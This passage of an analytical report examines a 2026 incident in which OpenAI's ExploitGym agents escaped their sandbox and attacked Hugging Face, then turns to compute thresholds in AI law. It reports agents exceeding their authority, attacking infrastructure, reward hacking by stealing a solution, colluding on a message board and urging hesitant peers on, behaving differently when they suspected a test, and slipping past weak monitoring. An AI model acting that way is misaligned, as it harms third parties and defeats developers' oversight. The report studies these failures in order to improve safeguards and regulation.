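The impossible tasks also had a large effect. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of the budget, because an agent stops when it solves its task, while one with an impossible task can keep going until its budget runs out.

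Training probably explains how the agents used that time. The attack came mostly from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind this model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

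Agents had also been leaving each other notes on the package server during training since May. OpenAI erased that message board when it rebuilt the server on 6 July, but agents had set up a new one within about a day of the tests restarting. They are unlikely to have done this so quickly by chance. However, the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover training.

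After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that it normally gives the model in ChatGPT. In these preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. If the budgets were comparable, which OpenAI does not say, a large budget alone can't have caused the attack. Most of the agents in July also did not join the board. About 6% took part if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and a smaller share did if it launched more.

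The budget therefore looks like a contributing cause. It gave agents that had learned to cheat several days to do so, on tasks they could not solve honestly and in a sandbox they could escape. Companies other than OpenAI have seen similar behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions across the major AI companies.

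### How risk builds up over a long run

The coverage formula also applies to the steps of a long run. If an agent has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of going out of bounds at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 1% over 100 steps and 63% over 10,000. To keep the risk of a 10,000-step run to 1%, a developer would need a model that goes out of bounds about once in a million steps.

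Real steps aren't independent, partly because some tasks are much more tempting than others. Suppose agents go out of bounds only on the 22% of tasks that are impossible, with a chance of 1 in 2,200 at each step. The average over all tasks is still 1 in 10,000 per step, but after 10,000 steps only about 22% of runs have gone out of bounds, instead of 63%. Stopping every run after 2,200 steps would cut the budget by nearly four fifths but the risk by only a little more than a third, to 14%, whereas removing the impossible tasks would eliminate the risk.

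An agent's earlier actions also affect what it does next. Each honest attempt that fails leaves it with fewer honest options, so later steps may be riskier than earlier ones. If it steals a password, the next break-in becomes easier.

The agents also influenced each other. On 11 July one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent hesitated because it thought that running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but it carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to join. One agent's success led hundreds of others to take part, which a developer could not have predicted by testing agents separately. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of attacking, about 12 would have done so.

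### Stopping a run

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI closed some of the holes and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later.

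OpenAI has since put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk code, so that a flaw in one should not be enough to let an agent out. It monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, and it requires monitors to read the reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

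If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over roughly four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. At that average rate, agents would take about 80 more actions during those 30 minutes.

OpenAI therefore wants severe alerts to eventually shut down a run automatically. According to its launch announcement for Astra, monitors in its products already automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, while a task running through the API ends. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

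OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident closely. The June alert also shows that staff can receive a warning, understand roughly what is happening and still let the run continue.

Ending the runs seems to work. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them but doesn't know why. The attack had already died down considerably before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

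### The authorised-target test

OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It placed a second flag in nearby infrastructure that was easier for the agent to break into than its assigned target, but that it had no authority to attack. The launch announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card reports 55.4% for Sol at maximum effort. Astra solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

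This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in a situation much like July's. OpenAI did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the improvement carried over to a new kind of task. But a score of zero does not rule out attacks. A model that made none in 1,000 runs could still have a true attack rate as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a launch of 20,000 agents, that would be 60 attackers, and in July one agent's success was enough to draw in hundreds.

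Astra may also have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI's monitor found that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

Related tests suggest that the zero doesn't generalize very far. In an experiment described in the system card, AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it's unclear whether it would do the same on a real network. But the clearer instruction reduced the rate thirtyfold, and it is a safeguard that takes very little effort to add.

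In OpenAI's own simulations of office work, where agents ran into access errors and similar barriers, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the message-board test mentioned earlier, Sol followed the unauthorised instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. These tests show a large improvement over Sol, but they don't justify giving Astra a large budget in a weak sandbox.

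### Capping the budget

A cap on tokens or time is the simplest safeguard, and it would have shortened the attack. But AISI's experiments showed that some dangerous abilities appear only at large budgets, so a developer who caps every test tightly may discover them too late.

Capping each agent separately would also be less effective than it seems, because agents that can communicate can pass on their work. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a successor, and agents launched on 10 and 11 July joined projects already under way. Some agents sought out others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own runs. To limit such a group, a tester has to cap the total budget for all the agents and clear out anything that one batch could leave for the next.

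Caps are more useful as checkpoints. A tester can release a large budget in stages and continue only after reviewing what the monitors have found. The tester still gets the high-budget results, and people can step in before a small violation grows into a campaign. Testing this way takes longer, and it relies on reviewers being willing to stop the run, which OpenAI's staff were not willing to do in June.

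Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and it is often hard to tell which. OpenAI now trains models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop. But a model may give up on a task it could have solved, in which case the test would understate its abilities. Testers can limit this by including some very hard tasks they know are solvable.

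Restricting budgets only in hacking tests would not be enough. In May, during ordinary training, an agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. After reasoning about the problem at length, it tried to reach the internet by attacking the same package server.

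## Laws that count training compute

A law needs a fixed rule for which models it covers. Legislators in the EU, California and New York based that rule on the number of operations used in training. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and more training used to mean a more capable model. But the number excludes the computation used for inference after the model's release.

### What the three laws count

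The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. According to its recitals, the total covers all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by AI models).

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

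None of the three laws counts computation after release. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations stays below the EU's threshold whether it uses a thousand tokens per question or a billion.

Inference does matter to how developers test models under EU law. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the AI policy research centre GovAI, that the EU's code of practice requires developers to account for inference compute. The code, which spells out the Act's duties for the most advanced models, lists inference compute among the things testers can adjust so that they don't underestimate a model's capabilities. Like the company frameworks described earlier, the code doesn't specify a number of tokens. It also applies only to models that the Act already classes as posing systemic risk. To cover a smaller model that becomes dangerous with a large inference budget, the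 EU's AI Office would have to use its power to designate models by their capabilities.

### Ord's two arguments

Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed out that governments were writing these laws assuming that more advanced AI would come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to inference-time reasoning. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) described two ways this shift could undermine the laws' training-compute thresholds.

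The first is that people can buy capability after training. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10²⁷. It would have no special legal status, even though it would be as capable as a model well above every current threshold. Few people could afford this for all their questions, but someone with a few important tasks might.

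Ord's second argument is that inference that uses a lot of compute can produce training data for a stronger model of the same size. A developer lets a model search or reason at length, trains a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, in rounds of 25,000 games, and within 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It was unclear whether the cycle would work as well for language models, and Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet been seen to use it successfully for them.

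The GovAI report is a more cautious revision of the February essay. In February, Ord expected inference to "derail" governance by training thresholds, but by October only to "complicate" it. Ord now argues that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, since they gain from extra inference too.

The report also describes how a shift towards inference would change what AI costs and who gets access. If the best model needs 100 times as much computation per task, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study them. Richer customers would get better answers. Providers could spread the work across many ordinary data centres, where governments would have more trouble tracking it than a single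 huge training run. Ord also expects export controls on chips and identity checks on cloud customers to become less effective.

Stolen or freely downloadable models would be worth less to anyone who wanted to serve millions of users, because that person would still have to pay for the inference. Ord adds, as the February essay did not, that someone who wants only the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon is an exception, because they have few questions to pay for. Extra inference would then let more models reach the necessary level.

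Part of this scenario is now out of date. Ord considered what would happen if pretraining stalled, at about the level of GPT-4 in the first version and GPT-5 in the second. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Developers are now adding inference compute to base models that are also improving quickly.

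### What a tenfold cut in training costs

In August 2026 Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, tested Ord's first argument on public benchmark results. MIRI has a direct interest in the answer, because it has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence that relies on limits on training compute. (The analysis doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.)

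Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they wrote, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. The analysis describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one order of training, but its own figures give

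1,600,000 / 111,300 = 14.4

which is 1.16 orders. A trade of 1.4 orders would mean 25 times as many tokens. Perhaps someone read "14 times" as "1.4 tens". The difference matters because the mistake makes inference look like a poorer substitute for training than it was. If the same trade held over the three orders of magnitude in Ord's example, the smaller model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens, not 16,000 times. Nobody has shown that it does hold that far.

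Tokens are also not operations. Developers who want the most from a fixed training budget increase the model's size and the amount of text by the same factor, so ten times the training compute goes with about 3.2 times the parameters. Each token from the smaller model then takes about 3.2 times less computation, and 14.4 times as many tokens take only

14.4 / 3.2 = 4.5

times as many operations. This is a rough conversion. Many developers now train models that are smaller than this rule suggests, and in mixture-of-experts models only the active parameters count. Still, cutting training compute by a factor of ten seems to have cost a factor of 4 or 5 in inference compute, at least for this score on this benchmark.

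Whether that trade reduces total computation depends on how much someone uses the model. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ operations train a model with about 90 billion parameters and 10²⁵ train one with about 290 billion. The token counts are totals for the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions. If the models answered each question once, the smaller one used about 10¹⁵ more operations per question. Training it took 9 × 10²⁴ fewer operations, enough to cover the difference for nearly 8 billion questions. A popular chatbot could answer that many fairly quickly, but a criminal group would never ask that many. For the people Ord worries about most, a small model that does more computation per answer therefore requires the least computation overall.

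No single exchange rate between training and inference compute will apply to every task. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench the smaller one gained more. Larger models tended to gain more than smaller ones on the harder benchmarks, so inference seems to be a weaker substitute for training on difficult tasks. Snell's experiments on mathematics suggested the same.

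### Why the scores level off

In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, scores level off past some number of tokens in every release period, and models trained with more compute did better at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what a model can achieve and that thresholds based on it remain useful. On agent tasks, however, AISI found that many performance curves were still rising at tens of millions of tokens.

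Both results can be right, partly because the token budgets are so different. A budget of 1.6 million tokens for all of GPQA Diamond is about 8,000 per question. AISI allowed thousands of times as many for one hacking task, though its count includes the tokens a model reads.

The tasks also differ in whether the model receives new information as it works. A model answering a science question receives none, so once it has recalled the relevant facts and checked its reasoning, more tokens will not supply a fact it never learned. An agent that runs a command gets new information from the result, such as which program a server uses, and can use it to choose the next step. A long task may consist of hundreds of such steps.

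The method may add to the flattening. Ruiloba Portilla's curves join the scores of different models, whereas AISI tested the same models with increasing amounts of inference compute. A model that writes unusually many tokens may do so because it is struggling, and such models could hold down the scores at high token counts. The data cover only single runs, not repeated sampling, and mostly on scientific and mathematical tests. They are reasonable evidence that a chatbot trained with 10²⁴ operations can't get a top score on a science exam by reasoning for longer, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent built on the same model could break into a network in two days.

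### Inference that goes into training

This analysis weakens Ord's second argument less. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether laboratories repeatedly train models on the products of expensive inference, but found that conditions for doing so were improving. Relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running a broad set of tests with a model of given ability has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year. That rate is very uncertain, since other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold.

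In the EU, inference used to generate training data counts towards the threshold, and it can make the total much larger than the training run alone. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if a model of the same size generates the training data and the developer keeps all of it, generation adds a third to the training compute. If the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every token kept. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations for training, which is below the EU threshold. Generating the data, including the discarded nine tenths, raises the total to 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is well above it. California's definition doesn't mention data generation, so under SB 53 a developer could more easily argue that generation doesn't count.

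Counting the computation still doesn't ensure that regulators learn about a model in time. Ord points out that a developer's duties under EU law begin when it puts the model on the EU market, so a company could go through several rounds of improvement and use the results internally while governments and the public knew only about its older products. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

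### Frontier models below the threshold

The thresholds have another weakness, unrelated to inference. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a forum thread, backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less.

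Such models are below the thresholds in California and New York. A commenter in the thread noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above them. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold has to follow SB 53's rules for companies. But the law requires a published report only for each new frontier model, meaning one above 10²⁶, so a company could release a leading model below that threshold without having to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law wouldn't require a less careful company to do so.

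The disclosure is also a problem for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. If developers need less computation for a given level of ability, a secret project can use a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide. BackslashN called this really bad news for most such proposals. The commenter was less alarmed and estimated that a model as strong as the first Fable would still take about 10²⁶ operations to train, even with this year's better methods.

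### What a law could measure instead

The main alternatives differ in what they capture and in how early a regulator can apply them:

| Measure | Available before training? | Captures extra inference after release? | Captures better training methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes | No | No |
| Size of the company | Yes | Covers the company either way | Covers the company either way |
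| Capability tests | No | Up to the budget tested | Yes |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | No | In pretraining only |

The smallest change would be to lower the threshold, which would leave a margin for inference. MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². If legislators want to cover any model that could match a 10²⁶ model by using 100 times as many tokens, the trade-off above suggests a threshold near 2 × 10²⁴. But that would cover many more models, most of them harmless at any realistic budget, and it would be harder to enforce because smaller runs need fewer chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible working rate for one Nvidia H100 chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days, while a run of 2 × 10²⁴ occupies fewer than 600 for the same period.

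Forethought published a narrower version, which keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ for most models but lowers it to 10²⁴ for those trained to make good use of long inference. Nearly every leading model in 2026 has had such training, so the lower threshold would apply to almost all of them. Ord also considered adding inference to the count, but saw a serious problem: current thresholds regulate dangerous models themselves, whereas the new one would depend on how people use them. The same downloaded model would be below the threshold on one person's computer and above it in a data centre.

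Legislators could regulate companies rather than models, as California and New York partly do by looking at revenue. The duties would then cover everything a large developer builds, including internal models and small models that use a lot of inference compute. This would help most with Ord's second argument, where the important model may never reach the market. But a well-funded laboratory with few customers has little revenue, and a criminal group that downloads an open model isn't a developer. A company rule works best alongside a way to identify dangerous models from small developers.

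The most direct approach is to test what a model can do. Ord suggests that regulators rely more on such tests and assume a significant inference budget. The EU could do this under its present law, but California would have to amend SB 53. A rule might impose extra duties for any model that can complete a certain kind of attack for less than $10,000. Legislators would have to update that figure as prices fall, and testers would have to pay for and spend weeks building the strongest scaffold they could. Training compute could still serve as a simple first filter for deciding which models to test, as long as a low figure doesn't permanently exempt a model.

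### A limit on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models by perplexity (a model's uncertainty about the next token), which would capture some of the progress that operation counts miss. Developers would also agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. None would cross the first limit until the industry had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought.

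Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.7, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. That is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Cotra and colleagues estimate that log-perplexity has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 before. Models would take about seven weeks to cross that range at the recent rate and eleven months at the older one.

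Laboratories divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexities per token hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, as long as everyone uses the same passage.

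Kaplan's reply raised three deeper objections, summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Another is that a developer could change its training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model.

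The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's training rewarded an agent for stealing a solution, which suggests that the danger is real.

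Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI down. They illustrate how a developer could game the limit with a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also warn that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, so progress could catch up very quickly if a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

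A perplexity limit doesn't account for inference-time compute, and neither does a count of training operations, because a model's perplexity is the same whether it answers at once or works for a week. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures are more closely related to the danger, but each can change with the amount of computation the model is allowed, so laboratories would have to agree on how much to allow before they could compare results.
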